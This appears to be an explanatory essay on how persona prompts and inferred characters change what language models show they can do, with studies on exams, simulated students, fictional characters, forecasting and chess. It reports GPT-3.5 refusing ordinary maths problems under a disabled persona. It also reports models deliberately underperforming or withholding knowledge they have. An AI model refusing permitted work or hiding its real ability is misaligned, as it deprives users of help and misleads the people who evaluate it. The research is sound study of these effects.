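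The game requires no factual knowledge, and every persona saw the same kind of record. Vicuna used that record better as a 20-year-old than as a two-year-old, so it was evidently capable of better play than it showed as a two-year-old. But Salewski and colleagues compared the ages only with each other, so the results don't show whether the adult persona played better than Vicuna does without a persona or the child personas played worse.

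Another of their experiments shows a much larger loss. ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car in the voice of each age, and an image-recognition model then matched photographs to the descriptions, with the cars' names removed. It matched 54.9% of the photographs correctly using the 20-year-old's descriptions and about 4% using the two-year-old's. The two-year-old had described different cars in similar terms, although ChatGPT's weights contained enough information to tell many of them apart.

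### An expert's lead over a non-expert

Salewski and colleagues also compared expert personas on MMLU. In each broad field, experts in the exact subject did best on average, followed by experts in related subjects and then unrelated ones. The researchers concluded that models can improve when they impersonate an expert in the task rather than a non-expert.

This comparison can't show that the expert persona helped. In the notation of the exam studies, an expert's lead over a non-expert is

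M(expert, T) − M(non-expert, T) = Adv(expert, T) − Adv(non-expert, T)

because the no-persona score cancels out. Suppose a physicist persona scores 60% on physics questions and a historian persona scores 50%. If the model scores 60% without a persona, the physicist added nothing and the historian lost ten points. If it scores 50%, the physicist gained ten points and the historian lost none. The lead is the same in both cases.

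The closest thing to a baseline in this experiment was a set of "neutral" personas: a student, an average student, a person and an average person. On ChatGPT, these did about as well as expert personas in related subjects. But the word "average" may itself lower a score, so they can't replace a condition with no persona.

A wrong answer can also be a reasonable reply for the weaker personas because of the prompt's wording. The model had to choose an answer as "if you were" the persona, and a historian might well get a physics question wrong.

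### Losses from stereotypes

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with 19 demographic personas and with no persona, using 24 sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. The model scored about the same when told "You are a human" as with no persona, so they used the human prompt as the reference for the demographic personas.

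None of the demographic descriptions implies less knowledge of these subjects, yet most lowered the score. The physically disabled and religious personas each lost more than 35% of the reference accuracy, and the religious persona lost 69% on college chemistry. The man, woman and Caucasian personas had no significant loss overall.

Many of the errors were refusals. When prompted to act as a physically disabled person, GPT-3.5 declined to do a mathematics problem and gave the disability as its reason, but it solved the same problem when prompted to act as an able-bodied person. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors but less than 11% for the political, racial and gender personas, whose errors were mostly wrong answers. Even on college mathematics questions that neither persona refused, the Trump supporter's accuracy was 39% lower than the Obama supporter's.

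Telling the model to avoid stereotypes or not to refuse had little or no effect. Adding expertise to the persona, such as changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled lawyer" for legal questions, worked much better. The expertise made up for a loss that the rest of the persona had caused, so the improvement isn't evidence that expert prompting helps on its own.

GPT-4 Turbo was less affected. It scored significantly lower on at least one set of questions with 42% of the personas, compared with 80% for GPT-3.5.

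### A weak student who gets the sum right

The personas that Gupta and colleagues tested lowered scores when they should not have. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite problem. The researchers told seven models to play a middle-school student who was weak at mathematics, lacked confidence and made realistic mistakes, but several models still answered nearly everything correctly. A one-sentence description of the student had made no difference in early trials, so the final prompt listed specific difficulties. The table shows the percentage of 100 GSM8K problems answered correctly, averaged over three runs. For the last column, each model reviewed its answer as the weak student and revised it to fit the role better.

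| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

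Only three of the seven models lost less than 5% as the weak student, though Senthil Kumar and colleagues write that most did. The other four lost between 12 and 29 points before any revision.

They illustrate the test with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. When the model plays the strong student, it works out that Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. When it plays the weak student, the student counts on their fingers, gets 8 for three threes, corrects it to 9, then adds up five nines and answers 44. The prompt had asked for comments on each sign of weakness, and the response labels the 8 as a careless error. The weak student's final answer is wrong even though the model can solve the problem, as its answer as the strong student shows.

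The same effect was larger for Claude, whose score fell from 99% with no persona to 27% as the weak student after revision. So on average, Claude answered at least 72 of the 100 problems correctly without the persona and incorrectly with it.

The strong student persona changed scores by between −1.3 and +3.0 points. Most models had little room to improve, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo each got about a quarter of the problems wrong without a persona. With the strong student prompt, which included an instruction to make no mistakes, they gained only 3.0 and 2.0 points, as the asymmetry predicts. One set of school problems can't rule out that another persona would do better.

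OpenAI's o1 also failed to play the weak student, but in a different way. It hesitated and made mistakes in the role, so its weak and strong students sounded clearly different, but it corrected the mistakes before giving its final answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that it did so because it was trained to check its own work.

### Students at a chosen grade

Making a model worse at mathematics does not make it resemble a particular student. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) compared eleven models with real students on 489 multiple-choice questions from a US national assessment. The models included Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini and two models specialised for teaching. They asked each model to answer as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12.

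They placed models and students on one scale with the Rasch model, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the test taker and b is the difficulty of the question. An average student has θ = 0, and a question that this student gets right half the time has b = 0. A student at the 90th percentile has a θ of about 1.28 and would answer that question correctly about 78% of the time.

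Without a persona, the stronger models scored well above the average student in mathematics in every grade. Grade-level prompts changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across both subjects and all three grades. Some weaker models came close to the average student without a grade-level prompt, but only because they made more mistakes.

Simulated students have been more useful for ranking questions by difficulty. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had open models role-play classrooms of pupils with varying proficiency and estimated each question's difficulty from their answers. The share of simulated pupils who got a question right correlated with real results at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. The simulated pupils could still be far too able overall, because a correlation can be high as long as the questions are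 ranked correctly. Gemma, the weakest of the models at mathematics, gave better predictions than Llama and Qwen. This may be because a model's real mistakes resemble pupils' mistakes more closely than feigned ones do, but the comparison does not isolate that cause.

Teachers who practise on a simulated pupil also need it not to know the material until they have explained it. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models prompted to act as novices tend to drift towards expertise. It instead uses machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from the model's weights. The aim is a novice that lacks this knowledge whatever role the prompt assigns.

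### Characters who know the future

The limits of a fictional character's knowledge are clearer, because the plot fixes what the character could have learned by a given date. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had models play 14 characters from four series of novels, each at a particular moment in the story. The prompt forbade any mention of later events, but a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school might still mention his marriage to Ginny Weasley.

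GPT-4o stayed within the character's knowledge in only 46.0% of its answers to questions about the character's future, according to a GPT-4 judge that had the correct timeline. Ahn and colleagues then added a step in which the model identified the book and chapter each question referred to. If the event was in the character's future, the prompt for the final answer included a warning. GPT-4o's score rose to 94.5%, while GPT-3.5's rose only from 29.0% to 47.5%.

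GPT-4o could therefore withhold the facts once it had identified them, which required knowledge of the later books. But this step lowered its score from 90% to 83% on questions about events the character had witnessed, because GPT-4o sometimes misplaced those events.

Leaving a fact out of an answer does not stop it from affecting the answer. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and asked them to forecast later events. Some of the events were covered by the models' training data and others came after it. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

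Without the instruction, the models forecast events in their training data much better than the other group of events. The instruction should have eliminated this gap, but it closed only 48% of it. Yet about 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no explicit reference to anything after the cutoff.

Some of the remaining gap could be because the later events were harder to predict. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On events after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so its lead on the earlier questions was not simply due to better forecasting. This is good evidence of leaked knowledge, although it comes from one pair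 of models and one quarter.

### Whether a novice character can answer

A defender of simulator theory might say that "withholding" misdescribes these cases, because no one behind the persona is keeping the answer back. When the text so far portrays a struggling child, the model may almost never give the right answer, however often it is sampled. On this view, a prompt that produces the right answer replaces the child with another character, so it doesn't show that the child could have answered. The same would apply to a weak chess player whom the model infers from a record of bad moves.

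Getting the right answer under another prompt can't show whether the model was withholding it or the character really couldn't answer, because both sides can agree that the weights contain the knowledge. The leaks in the forecasting and fiction experiments can't show this either, because a defender of the second view can say that the models played those characters badly. Cases in which the character does answer wrongly are more useful, because the right answer should play some part in producing the wrong one if the model is withholding it, and none if the character really can't answer.

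Exam scores are one way to check whether a model is using knowledge that its persona should lack. On four-option questions without a tempting misconception, a persona with no relevant knowledge should score about 25%. A score of 5% would mean that the model was avoiding the right answers, which requires some way of identifying them. A score of 25% would be less informative, because a model that can identify the right answers could also imitate guessing.

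In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied a truth probe to models playing historical characters. The probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the internal activity they produce in the model. The researchers ran it on false statements that the characters would have believed, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light waves. On their scale, an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1.

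Prompts made the models speak convincingly as the characters but hardly changed how the probe classified these statements. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per character raised their scores by only 0.05. When challenged, the trained models stood by the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time and by true statements from the same era 64.9% of the time. They often retracted the false belief while staying in character.

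A more intensive method trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's descriptions of itself. This raised the probe scores by 0.124, and the trained model defended the false beliefs 62.3% of the time and denied modern facts more often. Training may therefore bring a model closer to a character that really lacks modern knowledge, while a prompt seems to leave what the model treats as true largely unchanged.

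That favours the withholding interpretation for prompted characters, but not conclusively. The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether it is true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested beliefs about the world, so their result may also not apply to a novice who fails at algebra. A closer test would look for the correct answer inside the model while the novice writes a wrong one, then suppress that internal signal. If the novice's mistakes changed, the correct answer had been helping to produce them.

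Models trained only on old text can be compared with modern models that are prompted to act as if they lack later knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on text from before 1930. Unless later text slipped into the collection, no prompt can make Talkie recall the moon landing. Researchers could put the same questions to Talkie and to a modern model playing someone from 1929. If the modern model made the same mistakes and forecast the 1930s no better than Talkie, its answers would show no sign of later knowledge. Better forecasts would suggest that it was still using that knowledge.

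## Chess: playing strength inferred from the game record

A model can infer what kind of character it is writing from the text itself, without a persona prompt. In chess, the moves already played show roughly how good the players are, so a record full of blunders may lead a model to predict more blunders. Strength is also easy to measure, because a model can play thousands of games against an opponent of known strength. This lets researchers check whether a model plays below its ability when the text implies a weak player.

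### Game records and ratings

Chess players usually store games as text in Portable Game Notation (PGN). A record may begin with the players' names, their ratings and the result, followed by the moves in order. For example, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" means that each side moved a pawn and then a knight. The record doesn't show the board, so a reader has to follow the moves from the start to know where the pieces are.

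Elo ratings express strength as a number. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 50%, a player who is 200 points stronger expects 76%, and one who is 400 points stronger expects 91%. The curve has the same shape as the Rasch model's, with an opponent instead of an exam question. Ratings from different pools of players are not strictly comparable. Lichess, the free chess site that supplied the games for the two main experiments below, uses a related system called Glicko-2.

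### A skill estimate inside the model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, only to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games from Lichess. Nobody gave them the rules, but 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal. It scored 64% against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, which Karvonen rated at about 1300. By the tenth turn, none of the 100 games he sampled matched any game in the training data, so the model was not replaying memorised games.

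To predict legal moves, a model has to keep track of the pieces somehow. Karvonen trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probes were right 99.6% of the time on the larger model, compared with about 75% on an untrained network of the same size. He then erased a piece from the model's internal board without changing the game record. The share of its moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%, so the model was using this representation to choose its moves.

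Estimating a player's strength can also help a model predict the next move. Karvonen trained another probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using the model's activity from turns 25 to 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on the untrained network. This is a fairly coarse measure of strength, because the probe did not have to classify players between those ratings. Karvonen also had a probe predict the exact rating, and it was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

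The probe shows that the model's activity contains information about skill, but not that this information affects its moves. To test that, Karvonen averaged the activity over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a skill vector, v, which he added to the activity while the model played:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activity at one layer and α sets the size of the change. A negative α pushes the model towards weak play. The vector is the same in every position, so it can't specify which move to make.

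The table shows the models' percentage scores against Stockfish's lowest level, with draws counted as half a win. Games with random starts began after 20 random moves.

| Model and start | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, ordinary start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Smaller, ordinary start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Larger, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
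| Smaller, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

From an ordinary start, adding the vector raised the larger model's score by 2.7 points, while subtracting it lowered the score by 57.7. Karvonen suggests that the training games, whose average rating was 1690, were already better than anything the model could play, so it was already predicting good moves as well as it could and adding the vector could improve its play very little. He reported results for the best of several vector settings, which may slightly exaggerate the small gains.

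### Why random moves weaken play

The random starts left much more room for improvement. The larger model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and the skill vector raised it to 43.2%. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like those of very weak players, so the model predicts play to continue at that level. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 random starts as low-skill games.

The probe result alone would be weak evidence, because the probe was trained on real games to choose between only two categories and might have put any strange position in the lower one. The change in win rate is better evidence. A general push towards strong play should not have helped so much if the model's only difficulty were understanding the positions.

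The vector recovered about half of the points lost to the random moves, 26.5 of 52.9 for the larger model and 15.6 of 33.9 for the smaller one. The remaining loss may reflect a real limit on the models' ability, since random moves lead to positions unlike those in the training games. The vector may also be too crude to fully undo the effect of the low skill estimate.

Still, this is unusually direct evidence of a model performing below its ability because of the character its text implied. Pushing the model towards strong play helped most when the preceding text implied weak players. Similarly, an expert prompt should help most when a model would otherwise write as a novice. The analogy is limited, because Karvonen's vector came from thousands of real games and the words "You are a grandmaster" may not have the same effect inside a model.

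### Playing better than the players in the data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model that recognises strong players, but learns only to predict their moves, can play better than the best of them. Its 50-million-parameter models, called ChessFormers, were trained on Lichess games whose players were all rated no higher than a fixed limit. The limit was 1000 for ChessFormer 1000, and 1300 and 1500 for two others. The training data did not include the players' ratings.

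The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player in their training data. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed the highest rating in its training data. Each model played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The ChessFormers played better than the players in their training data only at low sampling temperatures. The temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the software chooses moves with the probabilities that the model assigns. At lower temperatures, it usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable move.

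Suppose a position has one good move and two tempting blunders. Anna and Ben each play the good move 45% of the time. Otherwise, Anna blunders with her queen and Ben blunders with his rook. A model learns from an equal number of games by each player.

| Player | Good move | Queen blunder | Rook blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| Ben | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| Model, temperature 1 | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
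| Model, temperature 0.5 | 57.2% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Model, temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model only reproduces the average of the two players, so it plays the good move as often as they do. In general, if each of k players is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, the model's average score is

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(player i)

and an average can't exceed the best of the scores that go into it. At a low temperature, the model effectively takes a vote. Anna and Ben each prefer a blunder, but they prefer different ones, so the good move gets the most support.

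The same argument applies to a single player who usually finds the best move but sometimes slips at random. At a low temperature, the model plays her usual move every time, so it performs better than she does without knowing any chess that she doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate ChessFormer 1000's possible moves in 100 games and find where a lower temperature improved its play. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the model's average estimated chance of winning per position from 37.8% to 39.95%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the benefit came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the model was mainly avoiding blunders.

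### When averaging fails

Now suppose Ben makes the same mistake as Anna and blunders with his queen 55% of the time. The queen blunder becomes the model's most probable move, and at a temperature near zero the model plays it every time, so it does worse than either player. Averaging many players removes mistakes only where the most common move is a good one.

Imitating one player can also remove the benefit of pooling many. If a prompt made the model predict only Anna's moves, it would again choose her queen blunder at low temperature. A character therefore helps only if it is better than the pool it replaces, and naming one expert may lose the correction that other experts' writing provides.

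Zhang and colleagues think that ChessFormer 1500 failed because stronger players' moves vary less. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not simply play like one rated 2000 with random mistakes. They found that, in positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied most in the games with the 1000 limit and least in those with the 1500 limit. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three sets of games and leaves out most middle-game positions, which hardly ever recur.

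The model's size could also explain the result. The two ChessFormers that improved both reached about 1500, so perhaps a model of that size and training can't play much better. Karvonen's larger model had as many parameters as the ChessFormers and learned from much stronger players, but it scored 64% against an engine rated 1300, which implies a rating of only about 1400. This comparison is rough because the two rating scales differ. Training a larger ChessFormer on the same games would show whether the limit was the variety of players or the size of the model.

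A model can outperform the people who wrote its training data when they make different mistakes, and also when they know different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. To test the first, they trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on text that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. Each of 100 experts had only 20% of the facts right, but the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. The correct answer only had to be more common than each wrong answer, and the experts' independent errors were spread over many wrong answers.

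Real people often share misconceptions, so a vote won't always help. A model may still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 80% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, while a doctor does the reverse. Each averages 55% across the two fields. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor writes 90% of the medical text, a model that imitates this text is right 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75% of the time in both fields, even without a low temperature. If both wrote equally about everything, the model would score only 55%.

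Abreu and colleagues express the condition for two experts, a and b, as

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is a's expected score on question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a wrote the text on that subject. In words, the better expert must tend to be the one who writes more about the question. This also suggests why an expert persona might add little on subjects where experts already write most of the text.

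A model may also go beyond averaging what people wrote by combining facts that no single author knew together. If one person wrote that a company's founder was born in Lyon, and another named Lyon's mayor, a model that learned both facts could name the mayor of the founder's birthplace.

Zhang and colleagues make a narrower claim for chess. They say the effect they found removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. The ChessFormers show that a model can outperform the best individual player in its training data, but not how much further other kinds of learning could take it. Researchers have also trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on a chess engine's evaluations of moves. One such model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without searching ahead, but the engine it learned from was much stronger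 than the players in the ChessFormer experiments.

### A completion model that played better than chat models

General language models are trained on much less chess than these specialised models, so people took notice in September 2023 when OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and it turned out to play well. It is a completion model, which continues a text instead of taking turns in a chat. OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, so it is not a base model.

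Slatton (2023) estimated the strength of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1800. The model beat a Stockfish level he rated at 1700 and lost to one he rated at 2000. GPT-4, a chat model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier, had lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, even when he described the board to GPT-4 and asked it to reason in steps. Mathieu Acher played hundreds of games to check the claim about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and in *Debunking the Chessboard* he estimated its strength at about 1750.

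In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave the same model an unfinished PGN record and had it predict the next move. The headers named the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800. Carlini thought the ratings made little difference, but he did not test this systematically. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand.

The model did not always choose moves that would help it win. When Carlini started a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move, the model brought out Black's king too, which is one of the worst replies available. People who play the Bongcloud are rarely playing seriously, and Carlsen and fellow grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura have played this double version themselves. The opening suggested that the players were joking, even though the headers implied that they were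 two of the best in the world.

Carlini also tested whether the moves leading to a position affect how well the model plays from it. He took chess puzzles from real games and used a program to find a different legal but absurd series of moves that led to each position. In one, a player gave away a queen for no reason. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd histories, even though the positions were the same.

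He suggested that the model may have inferred that the players were weak, or that it may have lost track of the board because the moves were so unusual. Karvonen's later experiment supports the first explanation for his own small models, where adding the skill vector recovered about half the loss. It doesn't show which explanation is right for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because nobody outside OpenAI can make the same change to that model's internal activity.

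### A grandmaster prompt for every model

In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that every model got the same prompt, which told it to be a chess grandmaster and choose its next move. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. The expert persona was evidently not enough to make the others play like experts, but no model was tested without it, so the test can't show whether it helped.

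Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves but gave the OpenAI models up to ten attempts at a legal move, after which the program picked one at random. An OpenAI model that knew good moves but wrote them badly would therefore have played some random moves. This may especially affect chat models. *Rauno's Shortform* mentions an earlier finding by Karvonen that many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct came from proposing illegal moves.

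Dynomight later got much better results from GPT-4o, a chat model. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that two changes to the prompt helped most. One was to include three examples of a game record with a valid next move. The other was to have GPT-4o write out all the previous moves before choosing its own. With these changes, it played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

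The three examples probably showed GPT-4o which task to do and how to write the answer, as in Reynolds and McDonell's account of GPT-3, because three examples can't teach a model to play chess. Repeating the moves also puts the new move directly after a continuous game record, which is how chess games appear in training data. GPT-4o must already have been able to play better than it did with the plain grandmaster prompt. Similarly, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes an earlier ChatGPT as playing at a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt, despite its reputation for illegal moves.

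### Training data, format and post-training

Dynomight originally proposed four explanations for the differences between models. Post-training might destroy chess skill that large base models have, or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have seen more chess games. The models' architectures might matter, or chess might compete with other kinds of data during training.

Training data best explains why OpenAI's models played better than others. OpenAI has said GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Willison thinks this explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess by late 2024. But data can't fully explain GPT-4o's poor play, because a different prompt improved it without further training.

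If GPT-3.5's training data had the same filter, the model would have seen few PGN records of weak play to contrast with strong play, which might also explain why Carlini saw little effect from the ratings in the headers. A lack of such records would make it slightly less likely that absurd moves led the model to imitate weak players, as he suggested, and slightly more likely that they confused it. However, OpenAI's statement is about GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 could have learned about weak players from other chess text.

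The format of the prompt explains the improvement in GPT-4o more directly. In another experiment, a researcher fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, on chess. It played much better when each game appeared as one block of moves than when the moves alternated between the user and the assistant. The format mattered even after this training, so misunderstanding the task was not the chat model's only difficulty.

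Post-training may contribute by making the chat format the model's normal way of answering, but it does not seem to have destroyed GPT-4o's chess skill. OpenAI also post-trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played well. Hackaday suggests that this model did better because it was trained extensively on instructions, but that can't explain the difference on its own, because the chat models that lost were also trained that way.

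Comparisons within other model families don't show a clear loss from post-training either. Rauno reports that Dynomight found a much smaller gap between the base and chat versions of those models. But the base models also received the grandmaster prompt as an instruction, whereas a base model would normally get an unfinished game to continue. The small gap could mean that post-training did little damage, that neither version had learned much chess, or that the prompt suited neither of them. Testing both versions with a plain PGN record would help separate these possibilities.

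The strong 2023 result probably came from both chess-rich training data and a format that let the model use it. It is unclear how much each contributed, because OpenAI has not released the data or a matching base model.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer chat models have not clearly closed the gap. At a Kaggle chess exhibition in August 2025, leading reasoning models still made illegal moves and simple blunders. *ChessBench* (July 2026), a summary of a chess benchmark, describes current frontier models' results as novice-level and attributes their weak play to losing track of the board.

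Its main evidence is that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time without a list of the legal moves and 73% of the time with one. But a model with the list only has to copy an entry, and more than a quarter of the answers were still not legal moves. Failing to track the board can't explain those errors. Some may come from the answer format or from not following the instructions, and the same problems could have lowered the 8% figure. The summary is also a weak source because Claude wrote it.

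Benchmarks that let a model manage its own turns measure more than chess skill. *LLM Chess* (2025) has models choose their own actions during a game and is designed to test instruction-following as well as reasoning. A model can therefore lose by failing to follow instructions, even if it never chooses a bad move.

These results suggest that newer models still often play worse in a chat than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did when it continued a game record, but they don't show that newer models have less chess ability. A fair comparison would give the old completion model and a current chat model the same opponent and the same rule for illegal moves, and try each with a continuous PGN record, worked examples and repeated moves. If the current model still played at novice level under all these prompts, a lack of chess skill would be a much more likely explanation than the chat format.

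## Base models and chat models with the same pretraining

Post-training changes a model's weights, so a base model and the chat model built from it are not the same weights playing two characters, as people sometimes describe them. If the chat model does better on an exam, post-training may have given it a new ability or may only have made a more capable character more likely. Comparisons that change only the prompt, the chat format or the sampling method avoid this ambiguity because the weights stay the same.

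### Changing the format but not the weights

A chat format is a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Chat models are trained on this format throughout post-training, so it works rather like a persona prompt by marking the next words as the Assistant's. In chess, for example, GPT-4o played much better when it first wrote out the game so far.

The format may also narrow what a chat model writes. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yun and others that structured templates reinforce the loss of variety that comes with post-training. However, a model can lose variety without losing knowledge. Measuring the format's effect on knowledge would require giving one chat model the same exam questions in its usual format and as a plain document, with a scoring method that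 works for both kinds of answer.

Base models can also be run in a chat format they were not trained to answer in. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in some tests, with an opening message that called the model a helpful assistant. They deliberately left out worked examples, and the base models often replied with badly formatted or meaningless text. With enough attempts, they still produced well-formed, correct solutions to hard problems.

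Worked examples can change a base model's score considerably. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which introduces a new base model, reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, though individual models responded differently. On harder problems, the examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so the developers removed them and sampled many answers instead.

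A base model therefore has no single score to compare with a chat model's. Yue and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 34.5% of MATH-500 problems per attempt. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports 49.8% for the same model and benchmark. The weights were the same, so they can't explain the difference. The two studies used different sampling settings as well as different prompts, so prompt format may not explain all of it.

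### Exams, assistants and ordinary speakers

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) includes an early comparison of a large model before and after post-training. Both versions averaged about 74% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. So, at least for GPT-4, post-training neither added nor removed much of the knowledge such questions test.

Post-training made the model less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. The base version came close to this on a subset of MMLU, while the post-trained version's probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Two models can therefore get the same exam score even if one model's probabilities are a better guide to which of its answers are right.

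Lin and others (2023) made base models act as assistants by putting a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. According to Kang and colleagues, the base models matched instruction-tuned ones in a broad evaluation while keeping their variety. This suggests that much of what made chat models useful in 2023 was already available from base models. The examples may have worked by calling up a helpful character or by showing what a reply should look like. Either way, the result predates most of the long reasoning training that developers now use, so it can't show that a few examples would replace that training.

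Kang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models on a different task, predicting what a human user would say next. The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters, and the conversations came from Reddit, chatbot logs and dialogues in which people worked on a task together.

One test compared how well each model predicted real people's words and its own. A model that imitated people perfectly would predict both about equally well. The base models came close to this, whereas the instruction-tuned models predicted their own text much better than people's. Kang and colleagues also report that the base models' replies were closer to human replies overall and more varied.

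The base models received the conversation as ordinary text, while the chat models were instructed to simulate the user, so the comparison changed the prompt as well as the weights. Still, it suggests that post-training can make a model worse at speaking as an ordinary person, even if it makes the model better at answering that person's questions.

Kang and colleagues got their best overall results by having the base model write several possible replies and the instruction-tuned model choose one, without rewriting it. The instruction-tuned model was apparently useful for judging which reply fitted the conversation, even though its own replies sounded less like a person's.

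### Solving a problem once in many attempts

Much recent post-training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and training makes the successful responses more probable. Single-attempt scores often rise sharply. This could mean that the trained model can solve problems its base model could not, or only that it solves the same ones more reliably.

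Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one problem, they sampled n answers, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 3 of 10 sampled answers are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. Averaging over all problems gives the model's score.

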